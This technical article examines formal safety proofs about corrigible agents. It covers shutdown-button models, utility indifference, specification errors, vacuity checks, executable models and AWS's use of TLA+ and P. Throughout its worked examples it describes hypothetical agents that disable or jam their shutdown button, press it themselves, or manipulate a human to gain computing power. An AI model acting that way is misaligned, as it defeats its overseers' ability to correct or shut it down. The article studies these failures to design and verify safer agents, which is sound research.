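# Executable models and specification errors in safety proofs about agents

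## What a safety theorem about an agent says, and how its specification can be wrong

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. Engineers have used it for decades on processors, operating systems and network protocols. Since the mid-2010s, a small group of researchers has applied the same kind of proof to artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions to pursue a goal. Much of their work concerns corrigibility, meaning that an agent does not resist when authorised people correct it or shut it down. They want a theorem showing that any agent of a certain design will not interfere with its off switch.

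A safety theorem about an agent applies to a specification, which is the formal statement of the system, its assumptions and the property it should have. A specification error is a difference between that statement and what its author meant. A valid proof does not correct the error, because it starts from the formal statement. Hardware and cloud engineers often pair their proofs with executable models, which are formal descriptions that a computer can run or search, so that people can examine the behaviour they have specified. This is also possible for proofs about agents, and a few researchers have tried it.

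### A robot with a shutdown button

Most theorems about agents use the Markov decision process or a close variant. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this process as having five parts: the states the environment can be in, the actions the agent can take, the transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward for each transition, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. The agent's utility is the discounted sum of its rewards. An optimal policy has the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes.

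Suppose a warehouse robot has a job to finish, and its operators may press a shutdown button before it does. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, used a three-step model of this shape; the numbers here are only for illustration. At the start the robot has three actions:

- Work: the operators press the button with probability 0.4.
- Block: the robot jams the button, so nobody can press it.
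- Push: the robot tries to press the button itself, and succeeds with probability 0.9.

If the button is not pressed, the robot finishes the job, which is worth 10 units of utility, or 9 if it spent time on jamming or pushing. If the button is pressed, the robot can shut down, which is worth *c*, or carry on, which is worth nothing. The designer chooses *c*, and there is no discounting. For any positive *c*, the optimal policy shuts down after a press, so only the robot's first choice depends on the value of *c*. The expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × *c* for Work, 9 for Block, and 0.9 × *c* + 0.1 × 9 for Push.

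| Value of shutdown (*c*) | Work | Block | Push | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 5.4 | Block |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 | Work |
| 15 | 12 | 9 | 14.4 | Push |

The best policy jams the button if shutdown is worth too little, and has the robot press the button itself if shutdown is worth too much. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results. In their simplest model, the solution is to set *c* equal to the most that the agent could get without a press, which is 10 here. For the robot, any value between 7.5 and 10.2 works, because jamming the button and pressing it both carry a penalty. As that penalty shrinks, the acceptable range narrows toward 10.

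### The form of the theorem

The example contains a small safety theorem. If *c* is strictly between 7.5 and 10.2, every optimal policy leaves the button alone and shuts down after a press. Published theorems have the same form: under assumptions A, every agent of kind K has property P.

The assumptions of the main theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describe a single round in which the agent can disable its off switch and act, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. They also include some inequalities between numerical weights. The agents maximise a weighted sum of five utility functions, which are, from highest weight to lowest, deference, preserving the switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The property is that every optimal policy waits for the human whenever it can, sends only true messages, and pursues its task within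 those limits.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) places conditions on both the agent and the human. The agent must shut down when told to. The human must ask for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has a lower expected value than stopping it. Shutdown must have an expected value of at least zero, where zero represents a neutral outcome. It follows that the human's expected utility is at least zero.

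A theorem of the same form can also show that agents will behave unsafely. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that an agent that meets a few innocuous-looking conditions will in many cases interfere with its shutdown button, either by keeping people from pressing it or by getting it pressed, even if this means giving something up. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must therefore violate at least one of the conditions, so a designer can look for a solution by considering which ones to drop. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that some natural replies to Thornley start by denying this condition.

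### The five desiderata

For property P, the usual starting point is a list of five desiderata from Soares and colleagues. In plain words:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
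5. In all other respects it pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five criteria for corrigibility. Ten years later, Nayebi still defined corrigibility by the same list, though the single-round theorem leaves out the fourth criterion because it requires more than one round.

The list has changed as later papers restated it. In the original, each item requires the agent's utility function to give, or not to give, the agent an *incentive* to do something. Nayebi words most of the items as rules of behaviour. Carey and Everitt also define their property through behaviour, partly because people can test behaviour without access to the agent's internals. For example, a robot that would gain from jamming its button but cannot reach it fails the second item as an incentive and passes it as a rule of behaviour.

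People also disagree about what belongs on the list. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, adds a sixth item. So two proofs that an agent is "corrigible" can establish different properties.

### Three questions to ask of a proof

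A safety proof about an agent can fail in three ways. The proof may not establish the statement, the statement may not say what its author meant, or the model may not resemble the world. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) sorts the failures of verified software in nearly the same way, into invalid proofs, wrong properties and wrong assumptions.

A proof assistant, software such as Lean or Isabelle that checks every step of a formal proof, can settle only the first question, and even there it can occasionally be wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success without a properly checked proof. At least three proofs from the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were wrongly accepted this way before Lean's developers fixed the bug. Failures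 of this kind are rare compared with the others.

Stricter proof checking does not settle the second question, whether the theorem statement expresses what was intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks, and even for the strictest it lists human error in the theorem statement as a remaining risk. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, warn that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

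Two studies counted mismatches between formal statements and their intended meanings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over about 10,000 Lean problems that researchers use to test theorem-proving AI. The checkers produced 398 machine-certified defects, such as statements with a counterexample or with assumptions that nothing can satisfy. Some of the problem sets overlap, so these figures do not give an error rate. In *FCP* (2026), a study of formal readings of hardware documents, all 98 readings were well-formed but only 44 matched the intended meaning, so being well-formed was little evidence that a reading was correct. The experimenters had planted contradictions and ambiguities in the documents, so a larger share of readings should match for ordinary documents.

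seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* answers the third question candidly. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware behaves as its formal model predicts. The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could flow. The developers know this is false because the model leaves out timing. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model.

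In *The Limits of Correctness*, presented at a symposium on accidental nuclear war, Smith (1985) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same gap. He argued that proofs of correctness for such systems should not reassure anyone, because a proof does not show how the model relates to the world. That seems too strong for proof in general, because a short list of explicit assumptions is much easier to examine than a whole system.

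*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that a system able to escape its inner enclosure would press its own shutdown button before it could do anything worse. The informal proof that this prevents dangerous AI takes one sentence, but it assumes that the designers foresaw every dangerous capability when they built the enclosure, that capabilities do not jump too far at once, that the AI really pursues the goal its designers gave it, and that people stop building stronger systems after the AI shuts itself down. Any doubt about the conclusion is therefore about these assumptions rather than the proof, and the last one is a prediction about human behavior.

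### Six kinds of specification error

| Kind of error | Example with the robot |
|---|---|
| Assumptions that cannot all hold | The robot gives up nothing from its job before a press, and also pays to make its helpers obey the button |
| A condition that never occurs | "The robot shuts down after every press", in a model where nobody can press |
| An undefined term | A payment that depends on the average result without a press, for an action that makes a press certain |
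| An objective that rewards the wrong thing | Compensation for a press, which leads the robot to press its own button after bad luck |
| A missing action | A model without Block, in which *c* = 5 looks safe |
| A missing requirement | No rule about helpers, so the robot stops and its machines keep running |

A theorem with contradictory assumptions is easy to prove, because anything follows from a contradiction, but it is useless because no agent satisfies them. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found such a contradiction while formalising a reference work on mathematical functions. An AI judge read an English back-translation of one formal statement and judged it faithful to the source, but a review of the proof showed that two of the hypotheses contradicted each other. The corrigibility desiderata carry a similar risk. Soares and colleagues observed that the fourth directly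 conflicts with a strict reading of the fifth, which requires the agent to act exactly like a maximiser of its normal goal until the shutdown button is pressed. No agent can satisfy both when obedient helpers take more resources to build than disobedient ones.

Nayebi's paper contains a condition that never occurs, which can be a harder error to spot. The second of its five utility functions penalises the agent for changing the chance that the off switch works. The switch works if the next state is a shutdown state when the agent waits and the human answers "off". But the paper defines the shutdown states to include every state that follows those two actions, so the switch works in every state, whatever the agent has done to it. The penalty is therefore always zero, and every policy passes the test of preserving the switch. The result that the agent waits for the human rests on a different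 utility function and is unaffected. The clause about the switch is vacuously true, a defect that hardware engineers have a test for.

The undefined term and the wrong objective both turn up in utility indifference, a design that compensates the agent for a button press, so that it gains nothing by preventing one. Write *U*<sub>N</sub> for the agent's normal utility and *U*<sub>S</sub> for the utility that rewards shutdown. After a first action *a* and a press, the agent receives *U*<sub>S</sub> plus a correction:

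*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*]

Here E[… | no press; *a*] is the average over cases in which the agent takes action *a* and no press follows. The correction makes every action's expected utility equal to E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*], whether or not a press follows.

If *a* makes a press certain, that average is zero divided by zero. A careful reader might notice this gap on paper. In Lean, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out, division by zero returns zero, so a direct translation of the formula would produce no error and would give a certain press a value of exactly 0. An agent whose other options all had negative expected values would then press its own button. The words in a specification can also be undefined. Soares and colleagues ask what "shut down" means for an agent halfway through constructing a building, when halting its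 heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby.

Where the formula is well defined, it rewards the wrong action. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. Building a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails is worth 10, because the coin then lands heads in every case where the button is not pressed, so the agent builds the arm. Their theorem that the agent will give up no utility to change the probability of a press is correct, but it does not rule this out.

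If the robot's model omits Block, Work scores 8 and Push scores 5.4 at *c* = 5, so it is a theorem that every optimal robot leaves its button alone. The omission counts as a misstatement if the author knew that the robot could reach the button, and otherwise as a false picture of the world. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong* acknowledges that its own categories blur in the same way.

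Missing requirements are the most open-ended kind of specification error. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an agent satisfying their definition could cure cancer while manipulating a human into giving it more computing power, since the good outweighs the harm and the human has no reason to ask for shutdown. Holtman reports a later case in which an agent provably meets every desideratum on the list but is still less corrigible than one would like.

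When an error makes a statement too strong, people usually find it when they try to prove the statement and fail. Contradictory assumptions, impossible conditions, missing actions and missing requirements make the proof easier, so they are the errors to expect in a theorem that someone has already proved.

### What a proof covers and what a run displays

A few lines of algebra prove the robot theorem for every value of *c* between 7.5 and 10.2, but the proof doesn't show what the robot does at any of them. A computer can show the robot's behaviour by solving the model for each whole-number value of *c* from 1 to 15. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this is routine when the probabilities are known and the states and actions fit in a table. The output is Block up to 7, Work from 8 to 10, and Push from 11 onwards. Somebody who had worried only about robots that resist shutdown,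 and had written a property covering only that, would see Push in the output and learn that the property was too narrow.

Running a specification on a single case can show that it is wrong. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a language model had to write a formal condition for pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. It wrote that the two numbers must not both be even. Incorrect code could pass a formal proof against that condition, but trying the pair (3, 6) exposes the mistake, because the condition accepts the pair even though 3 divides both numbers. Building a model to run also tends to expose contradictory assumptions, because no model can satisfy them.

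Running a model tests only the cases that are run. Runs at fifteen whole numbers do not locate the boundary at 10.2, and they leave every other press probability untested. Mei and Douglas check formal identities by evaluating both sides at sample points, and they warn that this check misses failures that occur only at isolated points outside the sample. If a model is finite, a computer can search all of it, which amounts to a proof about that model only. A run also leaves out whatever the model leaves out. Without Block in the model, the output at *c* = 5 shows the robot doing its job, and a person still has to check whether the robot could have reached the button.

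## Building a small model of an agent that can be run

Some formal descriptions of agents are almost programs already. The three-step shutdown model of Soares and colleagues has finite sets of actions and observations, and its equations fix the order of calculation. Once somebody supplies the sets and the numbers, a program can find the best last action for every combination of first action and observation, then choose the first action with the highest expected utility given those last actions. Other formalisms allow infinitely many states or unlimited time, so whoever writes the program has to choose a finite part to run.

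### From definitions to a program

For a model with a fixed number of steps, the work goes like this:

1. List the states. A state must record everything that affects what can happen next or what the run is worth.
2. List the actions available in each state.
3. Write the transition rule, a function that takes a state and an action and returns the possible next states with their probabilities.
4. Assign the utilities.
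5. Work backwards from the last time step to find the value of every state.
6. Print every optimal action in every state.

Working backwards means applying one formula repeatedly:

*V*<sub>t</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *V*<sub>t+1</sub>(*s′*)]

Here *V*<sub>t</sub>(*s*) is the highest expected utility the agent can still get from state *s* at step *t*, *P* is the transition rule, *R* is the utility earned on the way to the next state *s′*, and the value after the last step is zero. An action is optimal if it reaches the maximum. With ten states, three actions and five steps, computing these values takes 150 averages. Trying every policy would mean evaluating 3<sup>50</sup> policies, or about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

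In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) build a larger model in much the same way. Storm is a model checker for systems that involve chance, and their example is a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. They write the available actions and the transition rule as Python functions, and a library generates all the states reachable from the start. A reduced game has 90 such states and the full game has about 22,500. They leave out the number of players and the contents of the basket because neither affects who wins. They also split each round into a throw of the die and a move, to separate chance from choice. They advise simulating some runs and looking at a drawing of the states before checking any property.

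### The three-action button

This example is smaller than the warehouse robot, with numbers chosen to show a different problem. An agent can work, disable its shutdown button, or press the button itself. Disabling the button lowers the agent's score by 1, while pressing it has no penalty and always succeeds. If the agent works, a human presses the button with probability 1/2. A run scores 10 without a press and 0 with one. A press always ends the run, so obedience is built into the model, which covers only what the agent does before a press.

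Work is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, Disable is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and Press is worth 0, so the agent disables the button. The choice hardly depends on the guess of ½, since disabling is best whenever the human's chance of pressing is above 0.1.

Now suppose the designer gives the agent 10 units of utility whenever somebody presses the button. This is the simplest form of utility indifference. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) motivates the idea with a person who has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. An AI that minds being destroyed has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. With the bonus, Work is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, Disable is still worth 9, and Press is worth 10. The agent no longer disables the button, but it is now indifferent between working and pressing the button itself.

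A short Python program is enough for the whole model:

```python
from fractions import Fraction as F

def transition(action):
    if action == "work":
        return [(F(1, 2), "unpressed"), (F(1, 2), "pressed")]
    if action == "disable":
        return [(F(1), "disabled")]
    if action == "press":
        return [(F(1), "pressed")]

def solve(payment):
    utility = {"unpressed": F(10), "disabled": F(9), "pressed": F(payment)}
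    value = {a: sum(p * utility[s] for p, s in transition(a))
             for a in ["work", "disable", "press"]}
    best = max(value.values())
    return [a for a in value if value[a] == best]
```

Running it for several payments gives these results:

| Payment for a press | Work | Disable | Press | Optimal actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 | Disable |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | Work, Disable |
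| 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 | Work |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | Work, Press |
| 11 | 10.5 | 9 | 11 | Press |

Work is the only optimal action when the payment is strictly between 8 and 10, so a payment of 9 is better than 10, but only if disabling the button really costs 1. If the cost falls below 0.5, an agent that gets 9 for a press will disable its button again. A payment of 10 never gives the agent a reason to disable the button, however low the cost, but it makes Press tie with Work. The warehouse robot had no tie at 10, because pushing its button took time and sometimes failed.

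Even a model this small is easy to get wrong. If the states recorded only whether somebody had pressed the button, "disabled" and "unpressed" would be the same state, the penalty for disabling would vanish, and Disable would be worth 10 instead of 9. Volk and colleagues warn that states that a program treats as equal must agree on all the relevant information.

The fixed payment also avoids the division by zero in the general formula for utility indifference. Here the formula would fail for Disable as well as for Press, because disabling the button leaves no runs with a press to average over. A Python program would stop with an error at that point. In their guarantee for utility indifference, Carey and Everitt exclude such cases by assuming that, under every policy, the human has some chance of asking for shutdown and some chance of not asking. An agent that can reliably disable or press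 its button violates this assumption.

### Why every optimal action should be printed

At a payment of 10, at least one optimal policy leaves the button alone, but not every optimal policy does. The agent has no incentive to press the button, since pressing gains it nothing. The design therefore satisfies the ban on causing shutdown if the ban applies to the agent's incentives, but not if it applies to the agent's behaviour. Thornley's theorem, as Thorstad restates it, doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't cover indifferent agents. Under the theorem, an agent reliably prevents a press if it prefers the prospect without one, and reliably causes a press if it prefers the prospect with one.

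Someone who uses standard software may never see the tie. PRISM's *Strategies*, a manual page for another probabilistic model checker, explains that the simplest policies the program generates specify a single action in each state. Volk and colleagues mention that Storm's policies contain arbitrary choices. For the button, such a program might print Work, and the designer would conclude that the payment had solved the problem. Python's `max` function returns the first of several equal items, so listing Press before Work could change the answer.

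Rounding can hide ties too. Volk and colleagues solved the full board game with three different algorithms, and the winning probabilities agreed to only six decimal places. A program that compared numbers like these directly would find a single best action when two are tied, so the program above uses exact fractions. A modeller who has to use rounded numbers can count actions as tied when their values are very close, but this may include an action slightly worse than the best.

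Storing all the optimal actions takes little space. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that choosing any optimal action in each state gives an optimal policy. A model with 20 states and two optimal actions in each has over a million optimal policies, but a list of 40 state-action pairs describes them all.

If a checker returns only one policy, the modeller can still find out what the others do. Storm supports queries with two objectives, and Volk and colleagues use one to find the longest expected game among policies that win at least 60% of the time. For the button, the modeller can compute the highest and lowest probabilities that the agent presses its own button among policies with an expected utility of at least 10. These are 1 and 0, so pressing and not pressing are tied. In practice, the threshold should be slightly below 10 to allow for rounding.

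Theoretical papers often remove ties by assumption. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) first assumes that an indifferent agent does whatever is best for the person who set its rewards, and then shows that a tiny bonus for the desired actions can replace the assumption. A bonus of 0.01 for Work would make it the only optimal action at a payment of 10, but any payment above 10.02 would make Press the best action again. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) numbers all possible distributions over outcomes and has the agent pick the lowest-numbered one among the best. This makes the agent's choice well defined, which is enough for some proofs, but in the button example the choice between Work and Press would depend on the numbering.

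For most agents, exact ties probably almost never happen outside toy models, but utility indifference creates them on purpose. An agent that is exactly indifferent will also respond to any small advantage. If pressing the button saved electricity worth 0.01 units, this agent would press it. A tie in the printout therefore means that details missing from the model will decide what the agent does.

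An agent's acceptable actions can include some that are not optimal. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) shows how to compute a "multi-strategy", which allows several actions in a state and guarantees a property whichever of them the controller takes. In the paper's example, a robot must reach its goal in at most 5 moves on average. The best route takes 3.5, but the multi-strategy also allows a first move that leads to an average of 5. Finding the most permissive multi-strategy is NP-hard, so the computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the model, although *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) handles models with hundreds of thousands of states. This method suits an agent that only has to do well enough. If the button agent accepted any expected utility of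 at least 9, all three actions would be open to it at a payment of 10.

### Choosing a tool

Software engineers have several languages for models that can be run. TLA+ describes a system with sets and logical formulas, and its model checker, TLC, searches all possible sequences of steps. P describes a system as state machines that send each other messages. Alloy describes objects and the relations between them, and searches for small examples or counterexamples. PRISM and Storm check models that include probabilities. A modeller can also write definitions that run inside a proof assistant, or use an ordinary programming language.

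| Tool | Best suited to | Utility maximisation | Beliefs | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLA+ and P | Many components acting at once, with failures | Written by hand | Written by hand | Two copies of the system |
| Alloy | Small structures, such as which agent built which helper | Poor fit, as arithmetic is limited | A relation between situations the agent cannot tell apart | A relation between runs |
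| PRISM and Storm | Chance combined with choice | Built in | Built in, but sometimes only as bounds | Two copies of the system |
| Proof assistant | Running the definitions that the theorem uses | Written by hand | Written by hand | Written by hand |
| Ordinary program | Any small finite model | A few lines | A few lines | A few lines |

The main difficulty with TLA+, P and Alloy is that they search everything an agent *could* do, while most theorems about agents concern what an *optimal* agent would do. If a TLA+ model of the button allows all three actions, a check that the agent never disables the button will fail at every payment, including those where disabling is a bad choice. The modeller has to calculate the optimal actions first and restrict the agent to them. PRISM and Storm can do this calculation. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* describes an operator that returns the lowest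 or highest expected reward. Rewards in the Storm tutorial cannot be negative, so a modeller would enter the penalty for disabling the button as a final payoff of 9 instead of a payment of −1.

Beliefs matter when the agent cannot see the whole state, for example if it does not know whether its button is connected. The usual formalism is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which a policy depends on what the agent has observed so far. No algorithm can solve every problem of this kind, so Storm calculates upper and lower bounds. Volk and colleagues changed their game so that somebody steals fruit before the start. Players would then win with probability 0.666 if they could see the trees and 0.660 if they could not. With only a few time steps, an ordinary program can list every possible history of observations and solve the problem exactly.

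The person who builds the model may also be unsure of its probabilities. Storm accepts a range in place of a single number. When Volk and colleagues let each probability of the die vary by 1/36 around 1/6, the players' best chance of winning ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. This variation affected the result much more than the players' own choices did. This check takes little effort and is worth doing for a safety model with guessed probabilities.

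A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in the same run if one thing had been different. Carey and Everitt's definition translates directly into code. In their models, chance events are background variables, which together with the agent's policy determine everything else. The program goes through every setting of the background variables, runs the model once as it is and once with the change, and adds up the probabilities of the settings in which both runs fit the question. In the button example without a payment, one coin toss decides whether the human would press. If the agent worked and the human pressed, the agent earned 0, but would have earned 9 with Disable and the same toss. If the human did not press, the agent earned 10, and disabling would have earned it 1 less. So the agent would have done better by disabling the button in exactly half the runs. Storm can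 calculate a probability *given* that some event happens, but this compares different groups of runs, so it does not answer a counterfactual question.

Causal indifference, a later design that Carey and Everitt analyse, uses the same technique to remove the division by zero from utility indifference. It evaluates each action as if something outside the agent's control had set the button, first to unpressed and then to pressed, so no action can make either case impossible. The tie remains, however, because Work and Press both earn 10 when the button is held unpressed.

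In a proof assistant, the run and the theorem can share the same definitions, which avoids mistakes in translating one into the other. The definitions must be computable. Lean can evaluate a maximum over three actions with fractional values, but it cannot evaluate a definition that only asserts that a best policy exists, and its standard real numbers do not support this kind of calculation. General proofs often use both, so running the model requires a second, finite version. An ordinary program, such as the simulator Holtman used alongside a proof about corrigibility, is the quickest to write, but nothing guarantees that it matches the theorem. For a single agent with a handful of states, an ordinary program with exact fractions is usually the best place to start. PRISM or Storm becomes worthwhile when there are thousands of states, and TLA+ or P when several agents and operators act at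 the same time.

### Amazon's experience with TLA+ and P

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, have used formal specification and model checking since 2011. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) explain why in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. Newcombe was dissatisfied because bugs persisted in several successful systems that he had designed or reviewed, and some kinds of bug can permanently damage customers' data before anyone notices. He first tried Alloy, which another researcher had used to find serious errors in a well-known networking protocol, but found no practical way to express in it the data structures that AWS needed, such as changing sequences of nested records. He then moved to TLA+.

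The paper lists results for six components. PlusCal, which appears in some rows, is a language closer to ordinary code that translates automatically into TLA+.

| Component | Length of the specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage), network algorithm | 804 lines of PlusCal | Two bugs, then others in proposed optimisations |
| S3, moving data in the background | 645 lines of PlusCal | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
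| DynamoDB (database), replication and group membership | 939 lines of TLA+ | Three bugs, with error traces of up to 35 steps |
| EBS (disk storage), volume management | 102 lines of PlusCal | Three bugs |
| Lock manager, data structure | 223 lines of PlusCal | More confidence, but missed a bug |
| Lock manager, replication | 318 lines of TLA+ | One bug, and a check of an aggressive optimisation |

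Rath tested DynamoDB extensively with simulated failures and wrote detailed informal proofs, which uncovered several early bugs. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification, and ran TLC on a cluster of ten machines. TLC produced an error trace, which is a sequence of steps that leads to a violation. This one was a series of failures and recoveries that could lose data, and its shortest version had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it. Another engineer, Munteanu, specified an algorithm with a known bug that had taken months of testing to surface, and TLC reproduced the bug in seconds. His team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but when he added it to the specification, TLC found another error trace that led to the same problem.

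The bug that the engineers missed in the lock manager was a liveness failure, meaning that something that should eventually happen never does. They had not checked any liveness property, so an exhaustive search could not reveal it.

These are the users' own reports, without a comparison group, and Newcombe and his co-authors wanted colleagues to adopt the method. The traces are still strong evidence, because any engineer can follow one and see whether the design fails. Newcombe and another colleague also wrote very different specifications of one algorithm and found the same bug, which suggests that the results do not depend much on who writes the model. The evidence applies less directly to corrigibility, because Amazon's bugs came from long sequences of overlapping events, while the agents in most shutdown papers take two or three steps alone. It would apply more directly to an agent that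 builds helpers while several operators send it commands.

Amazon Web Services (2023) said in a talk that a search of the company's code had found more than 100 TLA+ models. But in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai report that many engineers struggled with the language because it resembles mathematics more than programming. AWS therefore added P, which it has developed since 2019. AWS programmers already build services that exchange messages, so P's communicating state machines were familiar to them. They can also check a running system's logs against a P model.

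The S3 team used P when it changed the service to guarantee customers that a program reading a file always receives the latest version. Previously, a program that read a file just after somebody had changed it might receive the old version for a while. The new guarantee required difficult changes to the index that locates stored data. The team modelled the new protocol, removed several design bugs early in development, and used model checking to test optimisations that it would otherwise have considered too risky.

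Engineers used both P and TLA+ to model how the Aurora database commits a transaction across several machines. This led them to a faster version that needs 1.5 network round trips instead of two and keeps all the original safety properties. AWS has also extended TLC with random simulation to estimate quantities such as response times. That brings probabilities into a TLA+ model, but a modeller still has to calculate an agent's optimal policy separately.

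## Checking that a proved property is not true for empty reasons

The property "if a press occurs, the agent is off" is true of any agent whose button nobody can press. In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so a conditional property holds in every model where its condition never occurs. A proof of the property doesn't show whether this is why it holds, and a model checker that finds no violation prints the same message whether the agent obeyed every press or its button was never pressed. Chip designers ran into this problem in the 1990s, and the tests they developed need few changes to work on agents.

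### Replacing part of a formula

Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, explain the idea with a circuit that receives requests. The specification is "every request is eventually followed by a grant". Suppose a model checker has confirmed it. A vacuity check then replaces one part of the formula with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy, and runs the model checker again:

- With "grant" replaced by something that is always false, the formula holds only if no request ever occurs.
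- With "request" replaced by something that is always true, the formula holds only if the circuit keeps issuing grants whether or not anybody asks.

If either of these stronger formulas also holds, the replaced part made no difference to the result. In general, a part of a formula does not affect the formula in a model if the model satisfies the formula no matter what replaces that part. A model satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula has such a part.

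A tool needs to try only one replacement for each occurrence of a part, the one that makes the property hardest to satisfy. That replacement is "false" if the occurrence stands under an even number of negations and "true" if the number is odd. "If request, then grant" means "no request, or a grant", so "request" stands under one negation and the tool replaces it with "true". The check therefore takes one extra run per occurrence.

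Replacing one occurrence at a time can miss an empty property if a term appears in it twice. For example, in "if the agent is off, the agent is off", replacing the first "off" gives "the agent is always off", and replacing the second gives "the agent is never off". Both are false of an agent that is off some of the time, so the check doesn't detect the problem. Ball and Kupferman describe another method, which replaces all the occurrences at once with the same arbitrary statement. This method detects the problem because "if *x*, then *x*" is true whatever *x* is. A modeller can write such a property by accident through a definition. If "off" is defined as the state that follows a press, "the agent is off after a press" is true by definition.

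It also helps to look for a witness, which is a run where the condition occurs and the property holds. The modeller can use any model checker to look for a run where the condition occurs, by asking it to prove that the condition never occurs. A counterexample to that claim is such a run. If the proof succeeds instead, the original property was true only because its condition never occurs.

A team at IBM was the first to treat this kind of check formally. Ball and Kupferman report that, in the team's experience, about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure summarizes experience with first runs, when mistakes are most common, so we can infer little from it about how many published theorems are vacuous.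 It does show that competent engineers often write empty properties without noticing.

Later experience was more mixed, and users of these tools did not regard every detected vacuity as a problem. For example, an engineer may check several designs against a standard list of properties, and a design that lacks a feature will vacuously satisfy the properties about that feature. A robot that cannot build helpers satisfies every rule about helpers in the same way. Someone has to decide for each vacuous pass whether the property's condition *should* have been able to occur.

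### Shutdown properties that hold without a shutdown

In the three-action button example, an agent can work, disable its button or press the button itself. The table shows whether the property "if a press occurs, the agent is off" holds for each optimal action, given different rewards that the designer might offer for a press. In several cases, the property holds only because no press occurs.

| Payment for a press | Optimal action | Property | Run with a press |
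|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disable | True | None |
| 8 | Work | True | The human presses |
| 8 | Disable | True | None |
| 9 | Work | True | The human presses |
| 10 | Work | True | The human presses |
| 10 | Press | True | The agent presses |
| 11 | Press | True | The agent presses |

The property is true in every row. The agent with no payment only maximises its score, and it satisfies the property by disabling the button so that no press ever occurs. Replacing "off" with something impossible turns the property into "no press ever occurs", which is also true for this agent, so the check reports a vacuous pass.

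At a payment of 8, Work and Disable are tied. If the model allows both actions, the model checker will find a run with a press, because the agent might work. It will then report no vacuity, even though an agent that always picks Disable never faces a press. The modeller should therefore repeat the check for each optimal policy.

When the payment is 11, the button is pressed in every run, so the property does not hold vacuously. But anyone who reads such a run will see that the agent pressed its own button. It is better to request a run in which the *human* presses the button and the agent then shuts down.

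None of these rows tests obedience, because the model ends the run at every press. To test obedience, the modeller has to add a step after the press in which the agent can either shut down or carry on.

Ball and Kupferman call a pass weakly vacuous if the condition never occurred in the simulated runs, and strongly vacuous if it cannot occur at all. If a human presses the button in one run out of a thousand, 100 runs have about a 90% chance of containing no press. So a weakly vacuous pass means either that the property is empty or that the modeller needs more runs.

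Carey and Everitt deal with the missing press by forcing one. Write *H* = 0 for a human's request to shut down, and *S* = 0 for the event that the agent and all its helpers have shut down. They define obedience as

*P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1

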